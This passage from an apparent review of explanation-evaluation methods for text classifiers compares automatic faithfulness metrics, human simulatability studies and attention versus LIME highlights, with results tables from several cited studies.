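Human and automatic scores agree well on which methods are worst. Random highlights score worst on every measure, and the version of LIME that uses less compute is second worst. The differences among the three best methods are too small to conclude much.

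The agreement is weaker for individual explanations. On film reviews, the rank correlation between AOPC and correct guesses was 0.37 and 0.29 for the two kinds of misclassified review, but only about 0.15 for correctly classified reviews, where workers could rely on the text. On the newsgroup posts, one group of correct predictions had a correlation of −0.16, so workers did slightly worse with highlights that had a higher AOPC. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, which fits the highest values but overstates the rest. Only five workers judged each explanation, and the resulting noise lowers any correlation, but including random highlights raises it because they are easy to tell from the others on both measures.

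Nguyen also replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones. With eight replaced, AOPC fell from 0.26 to 0.04, and correct guesses fell from 94% to 74% for correctly classified positive reviews. This is better evidence that the highlights affected the guesses, because the reviews and the model stayed the same. Workers also did better when the classifier was more confident, and a regression that combined the switching point, the classifier's confidence and the type of prediction explained only 18% of the variation.

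Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that they knew of no automatic metric shown to correlate with a human measure of explanation quality. They overlooked this result, unless correct guesses don't count as such a measure.

Jingyi Sun's dissertation, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, submitted in Copenhagen in July 2026, includes newer evidence on other kinds of explanation. Sun compares highlights of single words, word pairs and pairs of longer phrases. The phrase pairs did best on most properties, but there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human highlights. Sun also trains language models to score better on measures of faithfulness for written step-by-step reasoning. Training on some measures made the reasoning visibly more consistent with the answer, while others changed the text less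 noticeably. Sun infers that plausibility to people and measured faithfulness need not improve together.

That inference comes from a manual reading of examples, not from a rating study, and the examples were written reasoning rather than attention maps. The same dissertation also describes how Sun and colleagues used highlights to guide a model's written explanations. The explanations became more faithful by their tests, and people generally judged them less redundant and more helpful. Faithfulness and human ratings can therefore improve together, but each still needs to be measured.

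### Asking people to predict the model

Simulatability tests ask people to predict a model's output rather than judge whether an explanation is good, so their answers can be checked. In forward simulation, which Nguyen used, people guess the model's output for a text. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg reject quality judgements but mention forward simulation as a way to compare the decisions an explanation implies with the model's decisions.

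Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed several flaws of earlier tests. An explanation of the model's output for a text may give away that output, so in the forward test they showed people explanations for 16 examples and asked them to predict the model's outputs for different texts. People made these predictions once before seeing the explanations and again afterwards. The model was right on half of the texts, so people who always guessed the true label would be right only half the time.

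The 32 participants were students with some training in computing or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses on film-review sentences and tabular personal data. On the film reviews, they predicted about 63% of model outputs correctly before seeing explanations. The table below shows how accuracy changed after they saw explanations, with both kinds of simulation combined, and their average answers to "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

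| Explanation of the film-review model | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Average rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | 4.78 |
| Anchor: words that almost guarantee the output | +1.7 (±9.4) | 3.86 |
| Prototype: a similar training example | +3.7 (±9.7) | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary: edits that change the output | −1.9 (±13.3) | 3.85 |
| All four combined | +3.8 (±11.1) | 4.47 |

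None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Elsewhere, LIME improved predictions on the tabular data by 11 points, and prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points over both datasets. Those were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance.

LIME had the highest rating on text but almost no measured benefit. Hase and Bansal also tested the link between ratings and correct predictions for individual answers. When someone rated a text explanation 5 instead of 4, their chance of predicting correctly changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This range is compatible with either no relation or a modest one. The text classifier had an attention layer, but the attention weights were not among the explanations.

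Arora and colleagues chose a task where reading the text helps little, which was telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. People get this right only about 60% of the time, while BERT reached 89.8%. The 173 participants guessed a classifier's output for a review, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence. In the training rounds, they could watch the prediction change as they typed, and some groups also saw highlights, which were removed for the test rounds. These are the results for BERT.

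| Shown during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Confidence removed by test edits, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| Word scores from a linear imitator | 60.5% | 14.9 |
| The same, with a list of its strongest cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. Results on the editing task did differ between explanation methods, which is why Arora and colleagues recommend it. People may learn that a few words push the output in one direction without being able to work out how all the evidence adds up.

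Participants followed the highlights whether or not they helped. With LIME, 67% of first substitutions replaced a word in the most strongly highlighted fifth, compared with 51% with integrated gradients. Yet changing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less. The fact that people act on an explanation, or approve of it, is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

The most helpful explanation came from a linear model trained to imitate BERT's outputs. It matched 88.2% of BERT's outputs on a large set of reviews, but it has none of BERT's layers or attention heads. Its word scores are useful for understanding what BERT tends to do. Treating them as a faithful account of how BERT does it requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind much of the literature, but BERT and the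 linear model almost certainly reason differently.

*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, raises the same difficulty. If a model usually answers correctly, explaining the right answer helps to predict its output, even when the explanation was written without access to the model's internals. The benchmark therefore tests predictions on questions that differ systematically from the examples, where knowing the usual answers helps less. Good predictions still don't establish that an explanation is faithful, though a fully faithful and complete explanation would allow them. A faithful explanation can also lead to bad predictions if it is incomplete. For example, the network did use the highlighted words "quentin" and "clint", but workers couldn't work out the output without knowing the direction of their effect.

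Treviso and Martins included attention among the explanations they studied, as did Lai and colleagues in one experiment. Lai and colleagues averaged BERT's attention weights over the 12 heads of its last layer and highlighted the ten words with the largest weights. People then judged whether each review was deceptive. This tested usefulness rather than simulatability, because they had to find the truth, not predict the model's output. LIME's highlights for BERT helped them more than the attention highlights did.

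Part of that advantage may come from the colours. LIME gives positive and negative scores, so its highlights used one colour for evidence of deception and another for evidence of a genuine review. Attention weights are never negative, so their highlights used only one. Someone who saw mostly "deceptive" words could infer BERT's prediction, which was right for 90.9% of the test reviews, and adopt it. Showing LIME's ten words in a single colour as well would have tested whether LIME picked better words.
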